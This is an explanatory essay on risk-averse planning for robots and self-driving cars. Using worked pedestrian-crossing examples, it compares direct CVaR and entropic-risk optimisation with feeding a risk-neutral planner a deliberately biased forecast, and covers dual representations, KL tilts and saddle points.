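# Optimising a risk measure directly or biasing the predictions given to a risk-neutral planner

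## Two ways to make a planner cautious

Risk-averse planning is the study of how a machine should choose between actions when some of the possible outcomes are rare but severe. The machine may be a car near a crossing, a robot in a crowd or a set of valves in a stormwater network. An engineer can make such a system cautious by changing how it ranks its options, so that bad outcomes count for more than their probability alone would justify. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the ranking unchanged and supply a forecast that overstates the probability of bad outcomes. Control theorists have worked on the first approach since the early 1970s, as Smith and Chapman recount in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021). Deliberately pessimistic forecasts for robots are much more recent, and the paper that compared the two approaches was published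 in 2022.

### A pedestrian and two plans

A car approaches a pedestrian who is about to cross the road. The predictor, a model that gives a distribution over what will happen, assigns a probability of 5% to the pedestrian walking slowly and 95% to the pedestrian walking fast. The planner uses this distribution and a cost function to compare candidate plans and pick one. The cost function assigns a number to each outcome of each plan.

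Plan A keeps the car at its present speed. If the pedestrian walks fast, the car passes behind them and the cost is 0. If the pedestrian walks slowly, the car hits them and the cost is 100. Plan B slows the car down, which has a cost of 8 for lost time at either walking speed.

The expected cost of a plan is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. For plan A that is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5, and for plan B it is 8. A planner that ranks plans by expected cost alone is risk-neutral, and it picks plan A. Over many crossings plan A does have the lower total cost, at about 100 for every twenty crossings compared with 160 for plan B. But the whole 100 comes from a single collision, and expected cost does not take that into account.

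Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that ranking plans by their average outcome is a sound basis for safety. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They are equally critical of ranking plans by their worst possible outcome, because a car that must never crash would never drive.

Raising the cost of a collision can make a risk-neutral planner more cautious. If the cost is 200 instead of 100, plan A has an expected cost of 10 and the planner switches to plan B. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this quickly becomes "cost function hacking" and can lead to irrational behaviour. It also uses one number to represent both how bad a collision is and how cautious the car should be.

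Some systems choose actions with a policy instead of comparing plans each time they act. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and it is often a trained neural network. The designer then faces the same question during training, when deciding what the policy should minimise.

### Risk measures

A risk measure is a function that turns a distribution of costs into one number. Expected cost and worst cost are both risk measures, and those useful to a cautious planner lie between them.

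Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. The slow pedestrian accounts for 5% of cases, so if α is 10%, half of plan A's worst cases cost 100 and the other half cost 0, which gives a CVaR of 50. Plan B costs 8 in every case, so its CVaR is 8. A planner that minimises CVaR therefore picks plan B, and it does so for every α below 62.5%.

The general formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, is

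CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − t)] }

where C is the random cost and E the expectation. For plan A at α = 0.1, and for any t between 0 and 100, the expression in braces comes to 50 + 0.5t. Its minimum is at t = 0 and equals 50. One often meets a simpler definition, the expected cost given that the cost reaches a certain quantile. That version fails here, because the relevant quantile is 0, every case reaches it, and the answer would be 5. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the minimisation formula needs no assumption of continuity, so it also covers a cost with only two possible values. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) reaches the same number as a weighted average of the quantile and the mean cost beyond it.

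The quantile is also called value at risk, and banks long used it to measure risk. For plan A at the 10% level it is 0, so a planner that minimised it would treat a 5% chance of collision as safe. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for market risk in 2014, replacing value at risk with CVaR.

Authors differ on which end of the distribution α is measured from. Below, α is always the worst fraction of outcomes, so a smaller α means more caution and α = 100% gives the expected cost. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* uses α for the complement, so its α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10%. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions within three consecutive formulas.

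Entropic risk, the older measure in control engineering, has no cut-off. It is

(1/σ) · log E[exp(σC)]

with a risk-sensitivity σ greater than 0. The exponential inflates high costs far more than low ones. As σ shrinks towards 0 the measure approaches the expected cost, and as σ grows it approaches the worst cost. For plan A it is 5.2 at σ = 0.001, 8.2 at σ = 0.01 and 42.5 at σ = 0.05. Plan B stays at 8, so the planner switches just before σ reaches 0.01.

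Engineers usually interpret σ using the approximation that, for small σ, entropic risk is close to the mean plus σ/2 times the variance. When a cost is rare and large, this becomes inaccurate even at small σ. At σ = 0.01 it gives 7.4 for plan A instead of the exact 8.2, and so wrongly ranks plan A ahead. A value of σ also means little without the units of cost, because entropic risk does not scale in proportion to costs. If every cost doubles, CVaR doubles too, but the entropic risk of plan A at σ = 0.01 rises from 8.2 to 27.7.

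### Where to put the caution

The other way is to keep the planner risk-neutral and change the forecast. If the predictor puts the chance of a slow pedestrian at 50% instead of 5%, plan A has an expected cost of 50 and plan B's is still 8, so a planner that minimises expected cost slows down. Any forecast above 8% would have the same effect, but 50% makes plan A's expected cost equal to its CVaR over the worst 10%. A theorem guarantees, under mild conditions, that a forecast with this property exists for any single plan.

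Direct risk optimisation puts the risk measure into the objective of the planner or policy and leaves the predictor unbiased. The alternative is to keep the planner risk-neutral and give it a predictor deliberately biased to over-predict bad outcomes. In *RAP*, a paper from the Toyota Research Institute, Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) described this choice and proposed handling risk in the predictor rather than in the planner. Their test scene also has a slow and a fast pedestrian, though there the two are equally likely. They had two main reasons for their proposal.

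Estimates from a small number of samples understate rare dangers. Modern predictors usually generate sampled futures rather than a list of probabilities, and a planner that must decide within a fraction of a second has time for only a limited number. Suppose plan A has a true CVaR of 50, and the planner estimates it by averaging the costs of the worst tenth of its samples, rounded up to a whole sample.

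| Samples from the unbiased forecast | Chance that none shows a slow pedestrian | Average estimate of plan A's CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 |
| 4 | 81% | 18.5 |
| 16 | 44% | 37.5 |
| 64 | 4% | 45.4 |

With a single sample the average estimate is no higher than the plain expected cost, and all the caution has gone. When no sample contains a slow pedestrian, no choice of risk measure helps, because even the worst sampled case costs 0. Samples from the 50% forecast behave better. Their mean cost is 50 on average, however many there are, and four of them miss the slow pedestrian only 6% of the time. (One sample alone still misses half the time, so the toy example does not make the problem vanish.)

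The other reason is that a company may already have a large risk-neutral planner in its vehicles, and giving it a risk measure can mean rewriting its internal optimisation. A biased predictor replaces the old one without any change to the planner.

The strength of this second reason depends on the planner. A planner that already scores plans by averaging over samples needs little rewriting. The risk-sensitive planner that Nishimura and colleagues built for comparison differs from the risk-neutral one in using an estimate of CVaR instead of the average. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) makes a similar change in two structurally different planners for problems where the machine can only partly observe its surroundings. It applies CVaR to the cost of each step, which is easier to retrofit than the CVaR of a whole journey. The second reason is strongest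 for a planner whose optimiser relies on the mathematics of expectations, or whose code nobody wants to change.

Direct risk optimisation takes two forms, which differ in when the computation happens. In one, designers train a policy in advance, and the trained policy then maps observations to actions without calculating risk. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping the CVaR of its accumulated safety cost under a limit. Research on this form is active, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) is a recent example.

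In the other form, the planner computes risk online, at every decision. *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) combined a learned predictor of human movement with a planner that minimises entropic risk over the predictor's samples, and steered a simulated robot among more than 50 pedestrians. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) samples the movements of nearby obstacles and scores each candidate robot velocity by its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its danger. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) takes a similar approach for cars, but applies CVaR to the clearance from other vehicles instead of to a cost. Larger clearances are better, so this CVaR averages the smallest values.

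The 2020 paper points out that changing the level of caution requires only a new value of σ for an online planner, but retraining for a learned policy. The biased predictor of 2022 also avoids retraining, because it takes the risk level as an input that the user can set at run time.

### Tractability, interpretability and robustness

The approaches can be compared by three standards. The first is tractability, which is how much computing time, memory and energy a method needs. The choice of risk measure alone can determine this. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) report that, for a simulated stormwater system, optimising entropic risk took 10 minutes and optimising CVaR took 136 hours, both on 30 processor cores. Their code was not built for speed, but the gap has a structural cause. Optimising the CVaR of a total cost generally requires the algorithm to keep track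 of what has happened so far.

Han and Zhu's planner, which looks only a few seconds ahead, spends nearly all of its time simulating sampled futures, and CVaR adds almost nothing once the samples exist. They measured a latency of 429 milliseconds for a version with CVaR and 428 for one that used average risk, against 21 for a simple local planner. This is consistent with the case for a biased predictor, which aims to cut the number of samples, but biasing the predictor adds training time. For the road-traffic version of their model, Nishimura and colleagues trained the ordinary predictor in 6 hours 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The part that biases it took a further 4 days and 10 hours, because training has to estimate the risk from 64 and later 256 samples at a time.

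A system is interpretable if people can tell from its internals what it forecasts and why it acted. A separate predictor helps with this, and the 2020 paper lists explicit forecasts as an advantage over policies that go straight from observation to action. If the planner optimises risk directly, an engineer who inspects the car after it slowed down finds a 5% forecast and a rule about the worst 10%. With a biased predictor, the engineer finds a 50% forecast and has to know that it combines an estimate of what pedestrians do with a decision about how careful to be. Some risk settings are also easier to interpret than others. "The worst 10%" has a plain meaning, but σ in entropic risk has one only to the extent that the variance approximation holds.

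Robustness is how well the system performs when its predictor is wrong, particularly under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training. If the car moves to a district where 15% of pedestrians are slow, plan A costs 15 on average, but the risk-neutral planner still chooses it because its forecast remains 5%. Both cautious systems choose plan B, which costs 8. If the 5% forecast is correct, plan B costs 3 more per crossing than plan A. Neither system protects against an outcome that the predictor leaves out altogether. If the original forecast gives zero probability to a pedestrian stopping halfway across, that outcome is not among the worst 10% of cases, and a bias that only reweights the forecast cannot add it.

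## The theorem that makes the two equivalent for a single plan

In the pedestrian example, a risk-neutral planner given a 50% forecast of a slow walker computed the same number for plan A as the CVaR formula gave with the original 5% forecast. The match follows from a theorem about a class of risk measures called coherent. For any coherent measure, the risk of a cost equals its expected value under some more pessimistic forecast.

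### Four axioms and an ambiguity set

Artzner and colleagues proposed the axioms of coherence in 1999. Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, state them for costs. A risk measure ρ is coherent if it has four properties:

- Monotonicity: if cost X is no higher than cost Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Convexity: for any β between 0 and 1, ρ(βX + (1 − β)Y) ≤ βρ(X) + (1 − β)ρ(Y), so averaging two costs never produces more risk than the average of their risks.
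- Translation: adding a certain cost a to every outcome adds exactly a to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.

CVaR has all four properties, but several familiar measures lack at least one. Value at risk is not convex. Suppose each of two dangers has a 6% chance of costing 100, and they never occur together. At the 10% level, each has a value at risk of 0. The average of the two costs is 50 with probability 12%, so its value at risk is 50, whereas convexity would require at most 0. The mean plus σ/2 times the variance is not monotone. At σ = 0.05, a cost that is 0 or 100 with equal probability scores 112.5, while a guaranteed cost of 100 scores only 100. Entropic risk lacks only positive homogeneity, as doubling plan A's costs showed.

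The theorem, known as the dual representation, holds that a risk measure is coherent exactly when one can write it as

ρ(C) = max over q in Q of E_q[C]

where Q is a closed, convex set of probability distributions and E_q is the expectation under the distribution q. Q is the ambiguity set, which many authors call the risk envelope. It depends on the original forecast p and on the choice of risk measure, but the costs do not enter into it. The distribution q that attains the maximum does depend on the costs.

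It is easy to check one direction of the theorem, that the largest expected cost over any set of distributions satisfies the axioms. If every cost goes up, so does every expectation, including the largest. Adding a constant to the cost, or multiplying it by a positive number, does the same to every expectation and so to the largest. Convexity holds because the worst distribution for an average of two costs gives each cost an expectation no higher than that cost's own maximum. The other direction, that any risk measure satisfying the axioms comes from such a set, needs convex duality.

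The risk ranges from the expected cost, when Q contains only p, to the worst cost, when Q contains every distribution over the outcomes that p allows. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) derives a range of standard measures by writing down a set and then verifying which measure it produces. The set has an explicit form for CVaR and several other measures, according to *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021).

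### The worst-case forecast for CVaR

For CVaR over the worst fraction α, the ambiguity set contains every distribution q that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 10%, no outcome may become more than ten times as likely as the predictor estimated. A short calculation from the minimisation formula for CVaR shows why this is the right set. Take any q that obeys the limit, and any number t. Then

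E_q[C] = t + E_q[C − t] ≤ t + E_q[max(0, C − t)] ≤ t + (1/α) · E_p[max(0, C − t)]

The first inequality holds because replacing negative numbers with 0 cannot lower an average. The second follows from the limit on q. CVaR is the minimum of the last expression over t, so no distribution in the set has an expected cost above CVaR.

One distribution reaches it. This distribution raises the probability of the highest-cost outcome to its limit, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The remaining outcomes get probability 0. If t is the cost at which the total reaches 1, both inequalities become equalities. For plan A, the limit on the slow pedestrian is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which is where the 50% forecast came from.

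Suppose a plan has three possible outcomes. With probability 0.80 the pedestrian walks fast, at a cost of 0. With probability 0.15 they hesitate and the car has to brake hard, at a cost of 10. With probability 0.05 they walk slowly and the car hits them, at a cost of 100. The expected cost is 6.5. The worst 10% of cases consists of all the collisions (0.05) and a third of the hesitations (0.05), so CVaR is (100 + 10)/2 = 55. The procedure above gives the same answer. It raises the probability of a collision to its limit of 0.5 and assigns the remaining 0.5 to hesitation, so the worst-case forecast is (0, 0.5, 0.5).

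### The closest forecast with the right expected cost

Nishimura and colleagues do not train their predictor to reproduce this worst-case forecast. They impose a weaker condition, which is that the expected cost under the biased forecast q must equal the risk under the original forecast p:

E_q[C] = ρ_p(C)

Many forecasts satisfy it. In the example, (0.45, 0, 0.55) also has an expected cost of 55. To choose among them, they look for the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

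KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i · log(q_i / p_i)

The sum runs over the outcomes, and an outcome with q_i = 0 contributes nothing. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any outcome has positive probability under q but zero probability under p.

One can solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition on expected cost. Setting the derivative with respect to each q_i to zero makes log(q_i/p_i) equal to λC_i plus a constant, and therefore

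q_i = p_i · exp(λC_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(λC_j)

This is an exponential tilt of p. It multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. λ is chosen so that the expected cost under the tilted probabilities equals the required value. Here λ is about 0.0316, so before rescaling, the tilt multiplies the probability of hesitation by 1.37 and that of a collision by 23.7.

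| | Cost | Original forecast | Worst case in the CVaR set | KL-closest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.365 |
| Hesitating | 10 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| Slow | 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.541 |
| Expected cost | | 6.5 | 55 | 55 |
| KL divergence from the original | | 0 | 1.75 | 0.96 |

The KL-closest forecast leaves more than a third of the probability on the harmless outcome. It compensates by raising the collision probability to 0.541, which is 10.8 times its original value. The CVaR set allows a factor of at most 10, so this forecast lies outside the set.

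Nishimura and colleagues remark that it is generally difficult to verify whether their optimal forecast belongs to the ambiguity set. For CVaR and an exact tilt, the check is simple. A forecast in the set has an expected cost equal to CVaR only if it gives no probability to outcomes with costs below the quantile. A tilt never reduces a positive probability to 0, so the tilted forecast lies outside the set whenever the original forecast includes such outcomes. Plan A is an exception because its cost has only two values, so the expected cost determines the whole forecast and the two methods must agree.

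They also argue that membership in the set does not matter for robustness, since any forecast that meets the condition gives the planner the same number as the worst case in the set. This is correct for one plan with a fixed cost function, because the guarantee holds for any forecast that produces 55. The guarantee does not extend to other plans evaluated with the same forecast, because their costs in each outcome are different.

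The tilted forecast is also a worst case, but over a different set. It has the highest expected cost of all forecasts whose KL divergence from the original is at most 0.96. That limit comes from this plan's costs, so a different plan would generally have a different limit and therefore a different set.

### Existence and uniqueness

The appendix to the 2022 paper contains three propositions about the condition. The first proves that some forecast satisfies it, assuming that the possible trajectories form a connected set, that the cost varies continuously over them, and that the risk lies strictly between the lowest and highest cost. By the intermediate value theorem, some trajectory then has a cost equal to the risk, and a forecast that assigns this trajectory probability 1 satisfies the condition.

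This proves very little about useful forecasts, because a predictor that outputs one trajectory with certainty has discarded everything it learned about pedestrians. The proof also uses no property of the risk measure, so it would work for any number between the two extremes. The tilt gives a better argument when costs are bounded. As λ rises from 0, the tilted expected cost rises continuously from the original expected cost towards the worst cost. It must therefore equal the risk at some λ, and at that λ the tilted forecast still gives some probability to every outcome that the original allowed.

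The second proposition is that the closest forecast is unique. If two forecasts both have an expected cost of 55, so does any mixture of them. Because KL divergence is strictly convex, a mixture of two different forecasts at the same distance from the original would be closer to it than either, so two forecasts cannot tie for closest.

That result applies to distributions over trajectories, but Nishimura and colleagues optimise a distribution over latent vectors, which are short lists of random numbers. Their predictor first draws a latent vector from a normal distribution, and a neural network called the decoder then turns it into a trajectory. The bias changes only the distribution of the latent vector, so the KL divergence in training is between two latent distributions.

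The third proposition extends uniqueness to this setting by assuming that the decoder is volume-preserving, meaning that it maps a region of latent vectors to a region of trajectories of the same size. This requires a latent vector to have as many dimensions as a trajectory has coordinates. The assumption cannot hold for the models trained in the paper, because their latent vectors have only 2 dimensions in the simulation and 16 for road traffic, and a trajectory, as a whole sequence of positions, has more coordinates than that.

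It also appears stronger than necessary, because the argument from mixtures works directly on latent distributions if we assign each latent vector the cost of the trajectory it produces. The solution is again an exponential tilt. The more serious gap is that their network can output only normal distributions with independent components. A mixture of two normal distributions is usually not normal, so the argument does not establish uniqueness within that family. The exact tilt may also fall outside the family.

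The condition holds only approximately in training. Nishimura and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the difference between its two sides and increase the penalty's weight as training proceeds. They designed the penalty to penalise large overestimates of risk less heavily than underestimates. They acknowledge that the trained predictor may still underestimate risk when α is close to 0, where the rarest and worst outcomes matter most.

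The method resembles importance sampling, which engineers use to test vehicles against rare events. Importance sampling also draws dangerous outcomes more often than they occur, but it then weights each sample to recover the original expected cost. A biased predictor does not reweight its samples, because their average is meant to be the risk.

### Entropic risk and the game against nature

Entropic risk does not fit the theorem as stated, because it is not positively homogeneous. It belongs to a wider class, the convex risk measures, which satisfy the other three axioms. These have a dual representation with a penalty in place of a fixed set, as Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, explain. For entropic risk it reads

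(1/σ) · log E_p[exp(σC)] = max over q of { E_q[C] − (1/σ) · KL(q‖p) }

Any forecast q is now permitted as long as p does not rule out any outcome that q allows, but the penalty deducted is larger for forecasts further from p. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is 0 inside the ambiguity set and infinite outside. The formulation of Zhang and colleagues suits problems where nobody can say exactly which alternative distributions are plausible, because it does not need a boundary between plausible and implausible ones.

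The maximising forecast, q*, is an exponential tilt with λ = σ. For any forecast q, the expression in braces equals the entropic risk minus (1/σ) · KL(q‖q*), so it is largest when q = q*.

But the expected cost under q* is higher than the entropic risk, because the risk equals that expected cost minus a penalty, the KL divergence divided by σ. A planner that received q* and minimised expected cost would be too cautious. For example, if the cost is c·w, where c is a fixed number and w has a standard normal distribution, the entropic risk is σc²/2. Tilting moves the mean of w from 0 to σc and leaves its variance at 1, so the expected cost becomes σc², twice the risk. The difference is the penalty, since the KL divergence of the shifted distribution is σ²c²/2 and dividing by σ gives σc²/2.

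Nishimura and colleagues' condition avoids this error because it fixes the expected cost directly. In the normal example, it gives λ = σ/2, so the mean of w moves only half as far.

The difference for plan A can change the decision. At σ = 0.006 its entropic risk is 6.7, so a planner that minimises entropic risk chooses it over plan B, which has a cost of 8. The maximising tilt raises the chance of a slow pedestrian to 8.75%. Plan A's expected cost under that forecast is 8.75, so a risk-neutral planner slows down.

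KL divergence can also set a hard limit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the entropic value at risk, a coherent measure whose ambiguity set contains every forecast with a KL divergence of at most log(1/α) from the original. At α = 10% the limit is 2.30, and both pessimistic forecasts in the table lie within it, including the one the CVaR set excludes. The larger set makes the entropic value at risk more cautious than CVaR. For the three-outcome plan it is about 89, compared with a CVaR of 55.

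The link between exponential costs and an imaginary adversary is older than coherent risk measures. *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023) credits Howard and Matheson with introducing the exponential criterion for sequential decisions, and Jacobson with bringing it to control engineers. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (1973), Jacobson minimised the expected exponential of a quadratic cost for linear systems with random noise. He found that the best controllers were the same as those for two deterministic games, one cooperative and one noncooperative.

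In the noncooperative game, which corresponds to risk aversion, the controller faces an opponent who chooses the disturbance. A single step shows how the randomness drops out. Suppose the disturbance w is normal with mean 0 and variance s², and the cost is at most quadratic in w. The entropic risk then equals, up to a constant that the controller cannot influence in problems of this type,

max over w of { C(w) − w²/(2σs²) }

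The opponent picks one value of w and incurs a penalty that grows with its square. For the cost c·w and s = 1, the opponent picks w = σc, which gains σc² and incurs a penalty of σc²/2. The remaining σc²/2 is the entropic risk. A larger noise variance lowers the penalty for a given w. This fits Jacobson's finding that the optimal controller depends on the noise covariance. In the ordinary risk-neutral problem, the optimal controller does not depend on it and can act as if the noise will take its average value, a property known as certainty equivalence.

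Whittle (1981) generalised Jacobson's work. He showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds, in which the controller plans around an unfavourable disturbance instead of an average one. He also showed that a version of the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of a linear system from noisy measurements, still supplies the state estimate. The imaginary opponent later became a standard device, and *Zero-sum Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Games* (2016) notes that authors often interpret the second player in such games as nature working against the first.

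Traditional worst-case control also has an adversary. As Wang and Chapman describe it, the disturbance may take any value within a bounded set without penalty. That approach suits systems whose disturbances have known and stable bounds. In Jacobson's game, nature's disturbance is unbounded but penalised, and the penalty can be too small. If the cost is w² and w is standard normal, the penalty is w²/(2σ). When σ is 1/2 or more, the penalty no longer exceeds the cost, and the entropic risk is infinite.

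### Errors that the theorem covers

The dual representation shows that a plan's CVaR is also an upper bound on its expected cost when the forecast underestimates probabilities by no more than a fixed factor. If a plan's CVaR over the worst 10% is 55, its true expected cost is at most 55 as long as no outcome is more than ten times as likely as the predictor estimated. Suppose the true probabilities in the three-outcome example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The collision is then four times as likely as predicted, and the expected cost is 23, which is within the bound but well above the 6.5 that a risk-neutral planner would have expected.

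The guarantee covers only the average cost under the true distribution, not the CVaR. With the probabilities just given, the worst 10% of cases are all collisions, and the true CVaR is 100. A designer who wants protection against both bad luck and a faulty predictor cannot rely on the same margin for both.

Because the limit is a ratio, it gives least protection where the predictor is most overconfident. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.1% to a collision that costs 100, and every other outcome costs 0, the CVaR over the worst 10% is 1. If the true probability is 2%, the expected cost is 2 and the guarantee fails. The forecast was too low by a factor of 20, although the error was less than two percentage points. Raising the probability from 5% to 15%, as in the district with more slow pedestrians, is a far larger error in percentage points but only a factor of 3.

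For the same reason, neither approach protects against an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of 0. Multiplying 0 by ten, or by the finite factor in a tilt, still gives 0, and any forecast that gives the outcome a positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the predictor's forecast. In the dual forms of CVaR, entropic risk and entropic value at risk, Grand-Clément therefore allows only forecasts that also give such outcomes a probability of 0.

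Nishimura and colleagues keep the decoder fixed while they train the bias, so their biased predictor can only change how often it produces trajectories that the unbiased one could already produce.

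## Why one biased forecast can mislead the choice between plans

Biased expected cost matches risk for one plan at a time, but a planner has to compare several. With only plans A and B, the 50% forecast led to the right choice because plan B costs the same whatever the pedestrian does, so its expected cost is correct under any forecast. Adding a third plan can make the same forecast lead to the wrong choice.

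Plan C keeps the car at its present speed and moves it to the far side of the road. If the pedestrian is slow, they are still near the kerb, so the car passes in front of them at a cost of 0. If the pedestrian is fast, they are already on the far side, so the car has to stop and wait, at a cost of 12.

| Plan | CVaR, worst 10% | Expected cost, 5% slow | Expected cost, 20% slow | Expected cost, 50% slow |
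|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (keep going) | 50 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| B (slow down) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C (move over) | 12 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 6 |

A planner that minimises CVaR picks plan B. A risk-neutral planner given the 50% forecast picks plan C, because under that forecast plan C has an expected cost of 6. Plan C actually has a cost of 12 at 95% of crossings and 11.4 on average, so it is worse than plan B both on average and in the worst 10% of cases.

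One biased forecast can mislead the choice between plans because a slow pedestrian is bad for plan A and good for plan C. The CVaR ambiguity set for the worst 10% contains every forecast in which the probability of a slow pedestrian is between 0% and 50%. Plan A does worst at 50% and plan C does worst at 0%, so a forecast that is pessimistic about plan A is optimistic about plan C.

With a milder bias, such as a forecast of 20% slow pedestrians, the risk-neutral planner makes the right choice, plan B, although the forecast no longer reproduces the risk of plans A and C. The planner picks plan B for any forecast between 8% and 33.3%. Below 8% it picks plan A, and above 33.3% it picks plan C.

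The 20% forecast leads the planner to plan B only for this list of plans. Suppose the engineer adds a plan D that costs 0 with a slow pedestrian and 9 with a fast one. Its CVaR is 9, so plan B still has the lowest CVaR. But under the 20% forecast, plan D has an expected cost of 7.2, and the planner picks it. The planner now picks plan B only if the forecast is between 8% and 11.1%.

### When every fixed forecast fails

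Without plan D, and with plan B costing 11 instead of 8, plan B's CVaR is 11. This is still below plan C's 12 and plan A's 50, so plan B remains the best choice. A risk-neutral planner prefers plan B to plan A only if the forecast chance of a slow pedestrian is above 11%, and prefers it to plan C only if that chance is below 8.3%. Both can't be true, so no fixed forecast leads the planner to choose plan B.

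The planner switches directly from plan A to plan C at a forecast of 10.7%, where both have an expected cost of 10.7. If plan B costs less than that, some fixed forecast leads the planner to choose it. If plan B costs between 10.7 and 12, it still has the best CVaR, but no fixed forecast leads the planner to choose it.

With finitely many plans and outcomes, some forecast gives a plan the lowest expected cost, possibly in a tie, exactly when no random mixture of the other plans has a lower average cost in every outcome. If such a mixture exists, it has a lower expected cost than the plan under every forecast. The mixture's expected cost is an average over the plans in it, so under each forecast at least one of them has a lower expected cost than the original plan. If no such mixture exists, a standard separation argument in convex geometry shows that some forecast makes the plan's expected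 cost the lowest or tied for lowest.

Plan B, at 11, fails this test. If the car chooses plan A with probability 10.7% and plan C otherwise, its average cost is 0.107 × 100 = 10.7 when the pedestrian is slow and 0.893 × 12 = 10.7 when the pedestrian is fast, both below 11.

### Saddle points

The planner, who picks a plan x, again plays against an imaginary opponent, who here picks a forecast q from the ambiguity set Q. A saddle point is a pair x*, q* that neither side can improve on alone:

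E_q[C(x*)] ≤ E_q*[C(x*)] ≤ E_q*[C(x)] for every q in Q and every plan x

By the left inequality, q* is the worst forecast in Q for x*, so the planner's expected cost for x* equals the risk of x*. By the right inequality, x* has the lowest expected cost of any plan under q*. Any other plan's risk is at least its expected cost under q*, because q* belongs to Q, and that expected cost is at least the risk of x*. So x* has the lowest risk of all the plans.

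When plan B costs 8, the game has a saddle point at plan B paired with any forecast from 8% to 33.3%, but when plan B costs 11, there is no saddle point. In that second case, the planner can limit the worst-case expected cost to 11 if it moves first. If the opponent has to commit to a forecast first, it can force an expected cost of at most 10.7.

A saddle point is sufficient but not necessary for a fixed forecast to work. Suppose the only alternative to plan A costs 0 with a slow pedestrian and 60 with a fast one. This game has no saddle point. CVaR is 50 for plan A and 60 for the alternative, so it favours plan A. The unbiased 5% forecast also leads the planner to choose plan A, although the planner values it at 5 instead of 50.

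Statisticians call the forecast that the opponent would commit to the least favourable distribution. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, prove that a saddle point exists for a broad class of problems. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution within a given transport distance of the data, which measures how far, on average, probability must move between outcomes to turn the data into that distribution. Unlike those in the CVaR set, these distributions can give probability to outcomes absent from the data.

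Two of their conditions concern the plans. The set of decisions must be convex, meaning that any average of two decisions is also available. The cost must also be convex in the decision, meaning that the cost of an average of two decisions is never higher than the same average of their costs. A short list of plans fails the first condition. A planner that can choose any path satisfies it but may fail the second, because averaging a path in front of the pedestrian with one behind gives a path that hits the pedestrian.

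Even where a saddle point exists, a simple iteration can miss it. Suppose an engineer sets the forecast to the worst case for the current plan, lets the planner choose again, and repeats. Starting from plan A, the forecast is 50% slow and the planner moves to plan C. The worst case for plan C is 0% slow, so the planner returns to plan A. The planner never reaches plan B, even when plan B has a cost of 8. Averaging the two forecasts gives 25% slow, and under that forecast plan B has the lowest cost.

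Chen and colleagues' algorithm also relies on averaging. In each round, it computes the worst distribution for the current decision, adjusts the decision in response, and updates the running averages of the distributions and decisions. The number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The single least favourable forecast is therefore an average of many forecasts, each made for a particular decision, and a new set of plans generally requires a new calculation.

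A least favourable distribution can also be more complicated than a worst case for one fixed decision. With N data points and a decision of n dimensions, it may need as many as N + n + 1 distinct outcomes, while the worst case needs at most N + 1.

### Choosing a plan at random

Minimax theorems give conditions under which the order of moves makes no difference. They often allow random choices to make the set of decisions convex. Here the planner would choose plan A with probability 10.7% and plan C otherwise. That mixture and a forecast of 10.7% slow pedestrians form a saddle point, and plan B at 11 is no longer optimal. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) gives a small, starker example in which committing to either of two actions has a worst-case payoff of −M, but choosing between them with equal probability has a worst-case payoff of 0.

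A biased forecast alone would not produce the mixture. With a forecast of 10.7%, a risk-neutral planner rates plans A and C equally, and if it always breaks the tie in favour of plan A, it hits every slow pedestrian.

The mixture's value of 10.7 also depends on leaving the planner's random choice out of the risk calculation. The opponent may change the odds for the pedestrian but not the odds of that choice. If CVaR applies to the whole distribution of costs, including the random choice, the mixture has a cost of 100 with probability 0.54%, 12 with probability 84.8%, and zero otherwise. Its average cost over the worst 10% is then 16.7, compared with 11 for plan B.

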